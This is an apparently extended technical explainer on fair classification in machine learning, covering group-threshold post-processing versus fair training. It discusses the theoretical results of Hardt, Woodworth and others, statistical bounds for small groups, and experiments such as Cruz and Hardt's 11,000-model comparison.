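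Bayesian estimation expresses the outside information as a prior distribution. A Beta(16, 4) prior for a TPR carries as much weight as 20 earlier positives, 16 of whom passed the threshold. If 26 of the group's 40 positives pass, the updated distribution is Beta(42, 18), with a mean of 70% and a 95% interval from about 58% to 81%. If the majority's TPR is 80%, the gap has a nearly even chance of exceeding 10 points. The developer could then select thresholds much as FaiREE does, by keeping only pairs with a high enough probability of meeting the tolerance.

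The reliability of these probabilities depends on the prior, which supplies a third of the weight in this example but would supply five sixths in a group with four positives. Taking the prior from the majority group assumes that the groups are alike, which is what the developer was trying to find out. Anyone who uses a prior should choose it before looking at the results and report how the thresholds change under a different one.

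### Adjusting with unlabelled records

Unlabelled records are often plentiful, since every new applicant has a score long before anyone knows the outcome. Xian and Zhao's LinearPost needs labels to train and calibrate its predictions of group and outcome, but not to compute the adjustment. It treats each person as partly positive and partly negative, so someone with an 80% chance of repaying counts as 0.8 of a repayer and 0.2 of a defaulter.

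If the bank knew only the scores of its 200 group B borrowers, it could still estimate their TPR. The score bands, from highest to lowest, contain 40, 50, 50 and 60 people, with repayment probabilities of 95%, 80%, 60% and 20%. The expected numbers of repayers are therefore 38, 40, 30 and 12, so 78 of the 120 expected repayers, or 65%, pass the threshold of 60. With thousands of unlabelled applicants, this estimate would have almost no sampling error.

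Miscalibration, however, biases the TPR estimate. If 35% of the borrowers in the lowest band would repay, rather than the predicted 20%, the true TPR is 60%. Detecting this error requires labelled outcomes from group B, however many unlabelled applications are available.

Xian and Zhao bound the extra gap caused by a finite sample. If the smallest cell has a share q of the population, there are K cells and the developer has N unlabelled records, the bound grows in proportion to

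(1/q) · √((K + log(K/δ)) / N).

Halving the share of the smallest cell quadruples the number of records the bound requires, but only doubles it in Woodworth and colleagues' result for labelled data. Both are upper bounds, so the difference may reflect the proofs more than the methods. The bound on lost accuracy also contains a factor of 1/α, so a stricter tolerance requires more data.

In Xian and Zhao's experiments, classifiers set to meet a very small fairness tolerance often exceeded it on test data. They attribute this to sampling error and imperfect predictions of group and outcome. Calibrating the predictions on labelled data improved fairness or accuracy in many cases, though not consistently.

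Demographic parity needs fewer labels, because approval rates do not depend on outcomes. *Fair and Optimal Classification via Post-Processing* (Xian, Yin and Zhao, 2022) describes an adjustment that uses only scores and group membership. A poor score reduces its accuracy but not its fairness. In a group of 400 with a base rate of 10%, all 400 people can be used to estimate the approval rate, but only 40 can be used to estimate the TPR. However, equal approval rates do not make error rates equal, so demographic parity is not a substitute for equalised odds if the concern is wrongful refusals.

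### Simpler choices

A developer can also loosen the tolerance and report how uncertain the result is. The bank could keep its thresholds of 60 and 52 and state that group B's FPR is 5 points higher than group C's, with a 95% interval from 7 points lower to 17 points higher. This is defensible when the original gap was clearly larger than the remaining gap. Group B's TPR was 25 points lower under the shared threshold and is now 5 points lower, with an interval from 12 points lower to 2 points higher. These intervals are slightly too narrow because the bank chose the thresholds using the same records.

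Jiang and Dobriban automate one part of this choice. If no rule meets all the developer's tolerances in the adjustment set, their procedure multiplies the tolerances by the smallest common factor that makes them achievable. In their experiments this was rarely necessary, and the factor was close to 1. But the procedure does not allow for sampling error. With a tolerance of 5 points on COMPAS, the FPR gap on new people averaged 5 points, with a standard deviation of 3 points across 50 runs, so the gap must often have exceeded the tolerance. On the much larger census data, the average was 3 points and the standard deviation was 1 point.

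Equal opportunity alone is a reasonable choice when a "yes" is a benefit and the group has too few negatives to estimate its FPR. For the bank, the requirement would then apply only to the 120 repayers, rather than to both them and the 80 defaulters. Equal opportunity alone is harder to defend when a wrongful "yes" harms the person who receives it, as when a struggling student gets a "yes" and no advisor contacts them.

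Additional labels help most in the combination of group and outcome with the fewest examples. With 40 positives in one group, 1,000 in the other and true positive rates (TPRs) of 80% in both, the standard error of the TPR gap is 6.4 percentage points. Adding 60 positives from the small group reduces it to 4.2 points, but it stays at about 6.4 if they come from the large group. If 10% of the small group are positive, finding 60 more positives requires labelling about 600 of its members chosen at random.

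Labelling mainly high scorers finds more positives, but it makes the measured TPR too high. The developer can correct for this by weighting, so that if only one in five low scorers gets a label, each positive among them counts five times. Collecting labels is the best remedy when outcomes appear quickly and the decisions matter. A lender that has to wait two years for outcomes needs another policy in the meantime.

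Sometimes it is better to leave the thresholds unadjusted. With 40 positives in the small group and 1,000 in the large one, setting thresholds for a TPR of 80% leaves an average true gap of about 5 percentage points between the groups. If the original gap was probably smaller than that, the adjustment is more likely to widen it than to close it. This may be why the gaps grew in Putzel and Lee's three smaller data sets.

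Leaving the thresholds unadjusted is defensible when even the upper end of the interval for the original gap is tolerable. Finding no significant gap is not enough, because a test with 40 positives could easily miss a gap of 10 percentage points.

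## When adjusting a finished model can match fair training, in theory

Fair training can use all of a person's features to determine whether to change the decision about them, whereas group-specific thresholds can use only the person's score and group. This restriction doesn't reduce accuracy if the score already contains all the information about the outcome that is in the other features. Otherwise, the adjusted classifier can be much less accurate than a fair classifier trained on the same data.

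### When the score is the true probability

A Bayes-optimal score is the true probability of a positive outcome given everything the model may use, including the group. Hardt and colleagues prove that a developer who has this score can build an optimal equalised-odds classifier from the score and the group alone. No equalised-odds classifier that uses the full set of features, including any that fair training could produce, can do better. The theorem holds for any weighting of the two kinds of error. It also covers equal opportunity, demographic parity and any other criterion that depends only on the joint distribution of decisions, groups and outcomes.

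The proof starts with any fair classifier f, which may use all the features X and the group A. It replaces f with a rule that sees only the score and the group:

1. Look up the person's score r and group a.
2. Pick a random person from group a who also has score r, and call that person's features X′.
3. Give the first person the decision f(X′, a).

Suppose fair training produced a classifier that, among group B borrowers whose true chance of repaying is 60%, approves the third with the longest job histories. The replacement rule approves a random third of them. Job history can't separate repayers from defaulters among these borrowers, because the 60% already takes it into account. On average, 60% of the approved borrowers repay under either rule. The same reasoning applies at every score in every group, so both rules have the same true and false positive rates and the same cost. Thresholds,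 with a lottery where necessary, can then do at least as well as the replacement rule.

The argument fails if the score omits information that predicts repayment. If the model had ignored job history, the borrowers with the longest histories might repay 75% of the time, and replacing them with a random third would mean lending to more people who default.

Later work gives the best classifier as a formula. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026) restates the result for demographic parity and equal opportunity. When both errors cost the same, the best rule within a given tolerance approves a person if

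η(x, a) ≥ 1/2 + (λ/2) · w(x, a),

where η is the Bayes-optimal score, w depends on the fairness criterion, and λ depends on the tolerance. For equal opportunity with two groups, this reduces to one threshold per group. If the positives in groups 1 and 0 make up shares c₁ and c₀ of the population, the thresholds are 1/(2 − λ/c₁) and 1/(2 + λ/c₀). With shares of 40% and 10% and a λ of 0.1, they are 0.57 and 0.33. The group with fewer positives moves further from 0.5.

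If the group is unknown at decision time, a method can use predicted probabilities of group membership instead, as Xian and Zhao's does. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) proposes estimating these probabilities separately from the probability of a positive outcome, then putting both into the formula. In *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) extend the theory to outcomes with more than two classes. They prove that their fair-training and post-processing methods both approach the same best trade-off between accuracy and fairness as the data grow. So with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, there is no theoretical reason to prefer either.

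### When the score is only close to ideal

No real model outputs the exact probabilities. Hardt and colleagues measure how far an actual score R is from the ideal score R* by the conditional Kolmogorov distance:

d = the maximum, over groups a, outcomes y and thresholds t, of |Pr(R > t | A = a, Y = y) − Pr(R* > t | A = a, Y = y)|.

The distance d is the largest difference, in any cell and at any threshold, between the shares of people above that threshold under the two scores. Suppose 80% of group B's repayers have a true repayment probability above 0.6, but the model scores only 65% of them above 0.6. Then d is at least 0.15.

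If no single error has a loss greater than 1, the adjusted classifier's expected loss exceeds that of the best fair classifier by at most 2√2 · d. At any threshold, the FPR and TPR each differ by at most d between the two scores, so a group's point on the ROC plot moves by at most √2 · d. Hardt and colleagues argue that the groups' new hulls still share a point within 2d of the old optimum, and that the loss changes by at most √2 times the distance moved, which gives the bound.

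With a distance d of 0.15, the bound allows an extra loss of 0.42, too much to be useful. A more direct argument lowers the bound to 0.15. Raising the FPR of the ideal common point by d and lowering its TPR by d gives a new point that every group can reach with the actual score. If the new point falls below the diagonal, every group can instead reach a point between it and the ideal one. In both cases the extra loss is at most d.

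The distance can be large when a group has little training data, because it depends on the worst cell, not the average. Ordinary training minimises the average error over everyone, so a cell with 1% of the population barely affects the result. A model that has seen few examples from a group tends to apply the majority's patterns to it. The model could be almost exactly right for 99% of people and still have a distance of 0.3 because of the remaining 1%, and more data about the majority would not reduce that distance.

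A large distance does not always mean a large loss. If a model halved every true probability, the distance could be large, but the developer could halve the thresholds and make the same decisions. Developers also cannot calculate the distance without knowing the true probabilities, and the theorem does not account for sampling error.

### A classifier that discards useful information

Woodworth and colleagues constructed a case in which the adjustment fails completely even though a good fair classifier exists. Half the population is positive. The group, coded 0 or 1, agrees with the outcome with probability 1 − ε, and a feature X, also 0 or 1, agrees with it with probability 1 − 2ε. Among people with the same outcome, X and the group are independent. With ε = 0.1, the group agrees 90% of the time and X 80% of the time. In a population of 1,000:

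| Group | X | Positives | Negatives | True probability of a positive outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 360 | 10 | 97% |
| 1 | 0 | 90 | 40 | 69% |
| 0 | 1 | 40 | 90 | 31% |
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 360 | 3% |

The most accurate classifier approves everyone whose probability exceeds 50%. Here it approves all of group 1 and nobody in group 0, so its decisions don't depend on X. It misclassifies only 100 people, but its TPR and FPR are both 100% in group 1 and both 0% in group 0.

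An adjustment based only on these decisions can't distinguish between members of the same group. It can only approve some share of each group at random, and equalised odds requires that share to be the same in both groups. Since half the population is positive, any such random approval has an expected error rate of 50%, the same as refusing everyone.

A classifier that uses X alone, approving people with X = 1, satisfies equalised odds with an error rate of 20%, because its TPR is 80% and its FPR is 20% in both groups. The gap in error rate between this fair classifier and the adjusted one grows as ε shrinks. At ε = 0.01, the fair classifier misclassifies 2% of people, while the adjusted one still misclassifies half.

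Using the probabilities in the last column avoids the problem. A threshold of 80% for group 1 and 20% for group 0 approves exactly the people with X = 1. This works because the probabilities retain differences within each group that are lost in the model's yes-or-no decisions.

Tang and Zhang (2022), in *Attainability and Optimality*, prove a general version of this. Adjusting a yes-or-no classifier is equivalent to fair training with the extra constraint that, among people in a group who received the same original decision, positives and negatives have the same chance of a "yes". The rule based on X breaks this constraint. Everyone in group 1 originally received a "yes", but the rule approves 80% of the group's positives and 20% of its negatives. An extra constraint cannot reduce the lowest achievable loss, so adjusting yes-or-no decisions cannot achieve a lower loss than fair training that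 minimises the same loss over all available features. As Tang and Zhang point out, this doesn't contradict the 2016 theorem, which starts from the full probability score.

The choice of training loss therefore matters. Minimising squared error moves predictions towards the true probabilities, because the true probability is the prediction with the lowest expected squared error. The hinge loss, which support vector machines use, does not have this property. Woodworth and colleagues show that the predictor that minimises hinge loss in the example again depends only on the group, so a score from a model trained this way can fail in the same way.

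### How a restricted model brings the problem back

Training for probabilities is not enough if the model is too simple to express them. Suppose the developer minimises squared error but uses a linear model that can include only one feature. The group predicts the outcome better than X, so training selects the group:

| Model | Scores it can give | Squared error | Lowest error rate with equalised odds |
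|---|---|---|---|
| Best model using the group | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.09 | 50% |
| Best model using X | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.16 | 20% |

The first model gives everyone in a group the same score, so no threshold can separate them. If the adjustment must produce a fair score, the best it can do is give everyone 0.5, which has a squared error of 0.25. Fair training would have chosen X, with a squared error of 0.16.

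Woodworth and colleagues find the same failure with a milder restriction, a limit on the total size of the model's weights. With a limit of 0.3 in this example, training again puts all the weight on group membership. Developers use such limits to stop a model from fitting noise, and need them most when data are scarce. A small sample can therefore harm the adjustment through these limits, before anyone estimates a threshold.

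Without the limit, the best linear model is about 0.28X + 0.67A + 0.03. The weight on X is less than half the weight on the group variable A, but any positive weight on X would rank people correctly within each group, so thresholds could still recover the rule based on X.

Deleting the group from the features would also solve this artificial case, because only X would remain. In real data, other features usually reveal the group, and a restricted model might select one of them instead. Experiments are needed to determine whether this happens often enough to matter.

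### Fair training followed by a correction on new records

Woodworth and colleagues conclude that a developer should include fairness in training and then correct the result. Their two-step procedure divides the labelled records into two parts, which they take to be equal for simplicity:

1. On the first half, find the classifier with the fewest errors among those whose measured equalised-odds gap is below a chosen tolerance.
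2. On the second half, apply the Hardt adjustment to that classifier's yes-or-no decisions, again with a small tolerance.

Their guarantees depend on the number of records n, the smallest cell's share of the population q, and the permitted chance of failure δ. They also depend on the VC dimension V, a measure of how complex the available classifiers are. V is the largest number of cases that the classifiers could label in every possible way. For linear classifiers with 99 features, it is 100. Apart from the chosen tolerance and constant factors, the true gap after each step is at most:

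- √((V + log(1/δ)) / (nq)) after fair training
- √(log(1/δ) / (nq)) after the correction

The second bound does not contain V. With V = 100 and δ = 0.05, the first bound is about six times the second, so fair training would need about 34 times as many records to reach the same bound. As with detecting a gap, the number of records each method needs doubles if the smallest cell's share halves.

The difference arises because fair training searches through many classifiers, and some of them look fair by chance. The correction starts with one fixed classifier and chooses only four probabilities, two per group. Choosing thresholds for a score requires a somewhat larger search, but its size doesn't depend on the model's complexity either.

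Woodworth and colleagues use another constructed case to prove that fair training can fail in this way. In a version with concrete numbers, each available classifier uses a single feature. The first feature is wrong for 20% of people in every cell, so it is fair. Each of 100 other features is always right except for positives in one small group, where it is wrong 20% of the time. These positives make up 1% of the population, so a training set of 2,000 contains about 20 of them.

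Each of the 100 features has less than a 2% chance of making no mistakes in the training set, but there is an 84% chance that at least one of them makes none. Such a feature looks perfectly accurate and fair, so fair training selects it, even though its true TPR gap is 20 points. On another 2,000 records, the selected feature has less than a 2% chance of again making no mistakes, so the correction would almost certainly reveal a gap.

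The correction's guarantee doesn't depend on how the developer trained the classifier, so a developer who skips fair training and applies the Hardt adjustment to new records gets the same kind of protection against a hidden gap. The purpose of the first step, fair training, is to protect accuracy. Woodworth and colleagues prove that if a classifier has an equalised-odds gap of α, removing the gap raises its error rate by at most α. The correction can remove the gap by giving both groups the higher of the two FPRs and the lower of the two TPRs. In the earlier example with TPRs of 80% and 60%, the gap was 20 points. With groups of equal size, the correction raised the overall error rate by 7.5 points, from 27.5% to 35%. In the example with feature X, the gap was 100 points, so the bound didn't limit the loss of accuracy.

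The accuracy guarantee still contains V and q, so a complex model and a small cell can make the result less accurate even when the correction keeps the gap small. Each step of the procedure also uses only half of the small cell. The guarantee compares the result with the best exactly fair classifier of the type the developer is training. Tang and Zhang show that a classifier that makes no random decisions can satisfy equalised odds only under restrictive conditions on the data. If the only exactly fair classifiers available are approving everyone and refusing everyone, the guarantee is weak because it only ensures accuracy close to that of the better of these two.

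### Why the first step is hard to compute

The correction is a small linear programme, but the fair-training step is intractable for almost any useful type of classifier. That step minimises the number of errors, which stays constant under most small changes to the model's weights and then jumps. This gives an algorithm that improves the model gradually no information about how to change the weights.

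Developers usually avoid this by minimising a smooth or convex substitute, such as the hinge loss, which they can do efficiently for linear models. Woodworth and colleagues prove that adding equalised odds makes even this problem hard. In the worst case, no algorithm that runs in polynomial time in the number of features can come within 1/8 of the best fair linear model's hinge loss while keeping the equalised-odds gap below 1/8. The proof relies on a complexity-theory assumption that certain random logical formulas are hard to refute.

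The proof uses a population in which one small group, a sixteenth of the total, is a copy of a data set for which finding a good linear classifier is known to be hard under that assumption. Everyone else has one of two sets of features, so classifying them is easy. Their outcomes are set so that the natural rule for this majority has exactly the error rates that the best linear classifier would achieve in the small group. An algorithm could ordinarily ignore the small group and still have a low average loss. Under equalised odds, it also has to match the majority's error rates in the small group, which amounts to solving the hard problem.

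This result covers the worst case, and practical methods often find adequate solutions. Zhang and colleagues, for example, turn fair training into a series of ordinary training problems in which some errors are penalised more than others. Their theory shows what good solutions to these problems would achieve, but they can still be hard to find.

Woodworth and colleagues also propose a weaker criterion, equalised correlations, which is easy to enforce on linear models. If σ denotes a covariance and σ² a variance, a score R must satisfy

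σ(R, A) · σ²(Y) = σ(R, Y) · σ(Y, A).

For linear models, this adds one linear equation to the training problem. With squared error, the developer can also train without the constraint and correct the score afterwards with no loss. In the example with ε = 0.1, the correction multiplies the unrestricted linear score by about 2.14 and subtracts 1.42 times the group variable. Apart from a constant, the result is 0.6X, the fair model that uses only X.

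For linear scores, equalised correlations are equivalent to equalised odds when the features, group and outcome follow a joint normal distribution. A yes-or-no outcome can't be normally distributed, so a score can satisfy equalised correlations and still give different error rates in different groups.

### Constraints that hold only on the training data

Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, examined how far a fairness gap measured in training can be from the true one. They trained neural networks on the COMPAS data with and without penalties for unequal treatment of women and men. All the methods had larger gaps on new people than on the training data, especially with few training examples. Compared with ordinary training, some penalties slightly reduced the difference between training and test gaps, while others increased it, at most doubling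 it.

For equalised odds, measured as the sum of the TPR and FPR gaps, they prove that the average discrepancy is at most

√(2n · E[1/(s + 2)²] · I),

where s is the number of training examples in the smallest cell, E denotes an average over possible training sets, and I measures how much information the trained model contains about its training data. A model that memorises individual records has a high I. For a given I, halving the smallest cell's share of the population roughly doubles the bound, and it takes about four times as many records to compensate. This version of the bound can be too loose to be useful for large networks, so Laakom and colleagues also derive one based on changes in the fairness measure itself. It followed the observed discrepancies much more closely.

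Their theory suggested drawing half of each training batch from each group. On COMPAS, this reduced one method's demographic-parity gap between women and men on new data from 5.6 points to 4.2 with 250 training examples, and from 2.6 to 0.3 with 2,500. The improvement was much smaller where data were scarcest, perhaps because balanced batches repeat the same few records. These results concern demographic parity. For equalised odds, the bound suggests balancing all four combinations of group and outcome.

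Bastian, Leblanc and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Guarantees for Fairness on Stochastic and Deterministic Classifiers*, make a bound on the true gap part of the training objective. The developer first chooses a prior, a distribution over possible classifiers, without looking at the data. Training then shifts this distribution, and KL measures the size of the shift. In a simpler bound that they generalise from earlier work, the true gap exceeds the measured one by at most the sum, over the two groups, of

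√((KL + log(4√m/δ)) / (2m)).

For equal opportunity, m is the number of positives in the group. With 40 positives in one group, 1,000 in the other and δ = 0.05, the sum is 34 points even if training doesn't shift the distribution, and 54 points with a KL of 10. Training can keep KL small, but it can't remove the uncertainty that comes from having only 40 positives. If the measured TPR is 80% in both groups, the sharper bound that Bastian and colleagues derive gives about 33 points instead of 34.

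For comparison, the ordinary 95% margin for the TPR gap of one fixed classifier on the same number of new records is about 13 points. That margin is approximate and covers only that classifier, while the bound holds for every distribution that training could have chosen. These bounds show that a fair-trained model's measured gap can guarantee little when a cell is small, but they don't prove that any particular model is unfair.

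Repeated checks on the same data add to the problem. Zamani, Sadeghi and Skoglund (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints*, study demographic parity when a developer updates a model many times. If the groups' shares are p₀ and p₁, the average difference between the measured and true gaps is at most

(1/p₀ + 1/p₁) · √((κ + log 2) / (2n)),

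where κ limits the information that the final model contains about the training examples' groups and features. With 10,000 records and a group that makes up 10% of the population, the bound is 6.5 points when κ is zero and 26 points when κ is 10. For a group that makes up 1%, it is already 59 points when κ is zero.

Each update that uses the data can add to κ, and so can choosing among saved versions of the model. A developer who trains 50 models with different fairness penalties and keeps the one with the smallest measured gap has to count the information used in all 50.

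## Experiments comparing threshold adjustment with retraining

In theory, group thresholds match fair training when a model's scores are close to the true probabilities, and can fall far short of it when the scores leave out useful information. Only experiments can show which case is more common. The largest comparison strongly favours thresholds, but it used large data sets with large groups. There is less evidence from smaller and more varied data, and it is harder to interpret.

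### Fair training by reweighting

These experiments usually compare threshold adjustment with the reductions method, which Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018) described in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*. The method turns fair training into a series of ordinary training problems. It works with any learning algorithm that accepts a separate penalty for each decision about each training example.

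At first, a wrong decision costs 1 and a correct one costs 0. The method then changes the cost of a "yes". For a person in group a with outcome y, the change is

λ(a, y) / p(a, y) − Σ_b λ(b, y) / p(y),

where p(a, y) is the share of the training records in that person's cell, p(y) is the share of all records with that outcome, and the sum runs over all groups. The weight λ(a, y) is negative if the cell gets too few "yes" decisions compared with everyone who has the same outcome, and positive if it gets too many.

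Under the bank's shared threshold, 65% of group B's repayers get a loan, compared with 87% of all repayers. Suppose λ is −0.05 for group B's repayers and zero for the other cells. Group B's repayers make up 10% of the records, and all repayers make up 77%, so the penalty for a "yes" falls by 0.43 for a group B repayer and rises by 0.07 for a group C repayer. In effect, the next round of training counts each group B repayer as 1.43 people and each group C repayer as 0.93. The penalties for defaulters can change in the same way. If a "yes" to a defaulter ends up with a lower penalty than a "no", the algorithm treats that person as a repayer for the round.

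Each round has three steps:

1. Train a model with the current costs.
2. Measure how far each cell's rate of "yes" decisions is from the rate for everyone with the same outcome.
3. Raise the weight on any constraint whose violation exceeds the tolerance, and lower the weight on the others.

The rounds stop when changing the model or the weights would make little difference. The final classifier picks one of the models at random for each decision. If 30 out of 50 models would approve an applicant, the applicant has a 60% chance of getting a loan.

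A second version avoids this random choice by training a model for each point on a grid of possible weights and keeping the single model with the best trade-off. Equalised odds requires a search over two numbers when there are two groups and six when there are four. Agarwal and colleagues consider a search over six numbers computationally prohibitive.

Small cells are a problem here too, because the formula divides by the cell's share of the records. If group B's repayers made up 1% of the records instead of 10%, each of them would count as almost six people under the same λ. A few unusual borrowers could then have a large effect on the model. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, for most kinds of model, the amount by which the true gap can exceed the tolerance shrinks with the square root of the number of people in the cell, so halving it takes about four times as many people. Their theory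 also calls for a looser tolerance in smaller cells.

### The 2018 comparison

Agarwal and colleagues compared their method with the Hardt procedure on four data sets: American census incomes (48,842 records), COMPAS (7,918), law students' bar exam results (20,649) and occupations in the Dutch census (60,420). They trained logistic regression and gradient boosting models on three quarters of each data set and tested them on the rest. All the models could use the protected attribute as a feature.

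Threshold adjustment and retraining with the reductions method both usually removed most of the gap between groups with little loss of accuracy. The gaps left by threshold adjustment were not significantly different from zero. The reductions method sometimes made fewer errors than threshold adjustment while leaving a gap that was not significantly different.

A difference of several points can easily be statistically insignificant in test sets of this size. The COMPAS test set had about 1,980 people. If they were spread evenly over the four combinations of group and outcome, chance alone could produce a gap of about 6 points in a true positive rate near 50%. The reductions method may therefore have gained some of its accuracy by leaving a slightly larger gap. Agarwal and colleagues ran it with tolerances from 0.1 to 10 points, but chose the thresholds to give exact equality. They also set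 the thresholds on the model's training data, which can work badly for models that memorise that data.

### Two flaws in earlier comparisons

By 2023, researchers widely assumed that post-processing was simple but suboptimal. Cruz and Hardt argued that two flaws in earlier experiments had made it look worse than it was.

One flaw was comparing methods at different tolerances. Fair training usually leaves some gap between groups, while researchers usually set thresholds for exact equality, partly because popular software offered no relaxed version. This can make retraining wrongly appear better. In the bank example, suppose a retrained model left a gap of 5 points and cost the bank 390 units. It would look better than thresholds set for exact equalised odds, which cost 428, but thresholds with the same 5-point gap cost only 362.

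The other flaw was that the methods were compared on different base models. If a researcher applies thresholds to a logistic regression and compares the result with a fair version of gradient boosting, the gradient boosting model may win only because gradient boosting predicts better. The comparison is then weak evidence about the two ways of reducing the gap.

To remove this difference, Cruz and Hardt introduced "unprocessing". They take a model produced by any method, including fair training, and choose the group thresholds that give the highest accuracy, with no limit on the gap. They can then apply the usual threshold adjustment to the same scores, at whatever tolerance the comparison requires.

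Unprocessing should barely change an ordinary model. If the scores are calibrated within each group, the threshold with the lowest cost is the same for every group:

ℓ(1, 0) / (ℓ(1, 0) + ℓ(0, 1)).

The bank's three-to-one costs give a cutoff of 75% repayment probability, which matches its existing shared threshold. A model trained for fairness can change much more, because training has moved its decisions away from this cutoff.

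### 11,000 models

Cruz and Hardt tested 20 combinations of a learning algorithm and a fairness method. The learning algorithms were gradient boosting, random forests, neural networks and logistic regression.

| Method | What it does | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Ignores fairness | 4 |
| Learned fair representations | Re-encodes the features to hide the group | 4 |
| Correlation remover | Removes correlations between the features and the group | 4 |
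| Reductions, repeated rounds | Reweights examples and mixes the resulting models | 4 |
| Reductions, grid search | Reweights examples and keeps one model | 3 |
| FairGBM | Adds fairness constraints to gradient boosting | 1 |

For each combination, they trained 50 models with randomly chosen settings, such as the number of trees in a random forest, for a total of 1,000 models per test. Five data sets came from the American Community Survey, a large census survey, with race as the protected attribute. They used each of these in two tests, one with the four largest racial groups and one with only the two largest. A sixth data set, on medical care, brought the total to 11 tests and 11,000 models.

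In each test, they followed the same procedure:

1. Unprocess all 1,000 models on validation data, which had played no part in training.
2. Select the one with the highest accuracy, ignoring its gap.
3. Adjust that model's thresholds for a series of tolerances, one percentage point apart.
4. Compare the results on separate test data with all 1,000 models as originally trained.

At every tolerance in every test, the adjusted model was at least as accurate as any rival, within the 95% confidence intervals. One model with different thresholds therefore matched or beat hundreds of separately trained models.

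The selected model did not always come from ordinary training:

| Data set | Records | Predicted outcome | Training behind the selected model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACSIncome | 1.6 million | Income | Gradient boosting |
| ACSPublicCoverage | 1.1 million | Health insurance coverage | Gradient boosting |
| ACSTravelTime | 1.4 million | Commuting time | Gradient boosting with correlation remover |
| ACSMobility | 0.6 million | Change of address | Gradient boosting with reductions (grid search) |
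| ACSEmployment | 2.3 million | Employment | Gradient boosting with correlation remover |

In three of the five, a fairness method had produced the best scores. Cruz and Hardt suggest that such methods may sometimes generalise better, possibly because they use more computing time. A developer who follows their procedure should therefore include fairness-trained models among the candidates, judge them by the accuracy of their scores, and use the thresholds to control the gap in error rates between groups.

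They also checked whether fair training had produced a different kind of score. On ACSIncome, they unprocessed the models from the two strongest rivals, FairGBM and the reductions method with repeated rounds. Before unprocessing, these models had smaller gaps and lower accuracy than ordinary models. Afterwards, they overlapped with ordinary models on both measures. The scores were largely interchangeable, and most of the original difference had come from the decision thresholds. This agrees with the theory for scores that are close to Bayes-optimal, which gradient boosting may well produce on large tabular datasets.

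Adjusting thresholds was also much faster than retraining. Solving the linear programme usually took a few seconds once the model had scored everyone. Both versions of the reductions method took roughly 10 to 100 times as long to fit as ordinary gradient boosting, but FairGBM, another fair-training method, added relatively little time. Over the whole experiment, the median model took about 10 minutes to train and evaluate, but the average was 112 minutes because some of the fairness methods were so slow.

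### How far the result extends

The American Community Survey tests provide little evidence about small groups. The smallest data set had about 600,000 records, a fifth of which were used as validation data to set the thresholds. The tests also included only the four largest racial groups, which excluded those for which the adjustment would have been least reliable.

The number of two-group tests overstates how demanding they were. With only white and Black people included, the most accurate model for ACSIncome had a gap of 16 points, compared with 38 for four groups. The gap was below 10 points in the other four data sets, and for employment and change of address it was below 1 point, which left almost nothing for any method to correct.

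Cruz and Hardt excluded two popular smaller data sets: COMPAS, because of measurement problems, and German Credit, because it has only 1,000 records, dates from 1973 to 1975 and has coding errors that make it impossible to recover people's sex. These are good reasons to distrust results from those data sets, but excluding them left the experiment without a small data set.

Cruz and Hardt came closest to testing a small dataset with the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey, which had 49,075 records. They used 23,380 for training, 10,020 for validation and 15,675 for testing. The models predicted whether a person would use medical services at least ten times in a year, and the groups were Hispanic, non-Hispanic white and non-white. The model with adjusted thresholds again matched or beat the other methods, but the confidence intervals were the widest in the study. Wide intervals make it easier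 for one method to appear to match another, so this test is weaker evidence than the others.

Even this data set was large compared with many real adjustment sets. Its validation set averaged about 1,670 records for each combination of group and outcome, while the small group in the earlier examples had 40 positives. Cruz and Hardt acknowledge that models trained on smaller data sets may produce scores further from the ideal. They leave open when thresholds lose their advantage, and they did not test images or text.

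### A more varied collection of data

Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Begins with Data*, assembled a much more varied collection called FairGround, with 44 tabular data sets ranging from 118 to over 3.2 million records. Eleven have fewer than 2,000 records, although four of those are versions of the German credit data. The researchers paired the data sets with different protected attributes, and combinations of attributes, to create 136 scenarios. For each scenario, they trained seven fairness methods and an ordinary logistic regression on five random splits, producing 5,440 models in total.

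No method was consistently best. Grid search, adversarial debiasing and learned fair representations tended to rank well, but their rankings varied widely between scenarios. Learned fair representations sometimes failed to produce a usable model. Many interventions changed accuracy or fairness by at most one percentage point compared with the ordinary model.

The post-processing method gave the smallest equalised-odds gap on at least one data set in the full collection, but never on Adult, COMPAS or German Credit, the three that fairness researchers use most. Someone who tested only those three could conclude that the method was never the best choice.

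Simson and colleagues then trained random forests to predict each method's performance from the characteristics of the data. How accurately the other features predicted a person's group mattered for every method. Differences in base rates mattered a great deal for some methods and hardly at all for others.

These unstable rankings do not contradict Cruz and Hardt, because the comparison has both of the flaws they identified. The post-processing method used logistic regression, for example, while adversarial debiasing trains a neural network. The comparison also ranked methods separately on accuracy and fairness, rather than comparing their accuracy at the same gap.

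It is also unclear which post-processing method Simson and colleagues ran. They name the Hardt procedure in their description, but their results list "CalibratedEqOdds", AI Fairness 360's name for the calibration-preserving method of Pleiss and colleagues. Their published formula for the equalised-odds gap compares only true positive rates. They describe their results as illustrative, and the results are best read as a warning against generalising from a few data sets.

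### When the group is unknown at decision time

Fair training has a practical advantage when the developer does not know an applicant's group or may not lawfully use it in the decision. Under this restriction, Xian and Zhao tested their own method, LinearPost, which replaces the known group with predicted probabilities. They compared it with two fair-training methods, the reductions method (run for 50 rounds) and adversarial training.

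The experiments used COMPAS (5,278 records), Adult (48,842), ACSIncome (1,664,500) and 393,423 short biographies. For the biographies, the models had to identify each person's job from 28 possibilities, with similar error rates for women and men. With so many outcomes, equalised odds required 3,136 constraints. The implementation of the reductions method handled only yes-or-no outcomes, so adversarial training was the only fair-training method compared with threshold adjustment on the biographies.

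Fair training could reach higher accuracy than LinearPost, but in most cases it could not reduce the gap as far, especially when there were more than two outcomes. Xian and Zhao attribute this mainly to fair training being harder to optimise. The reductions method may need more rounds than a developer can practically run, and adversarial training can be unstable because it trains two models with conflicting objectives. LinearPost only has to solve a linear programme, which a computer can do exactly.

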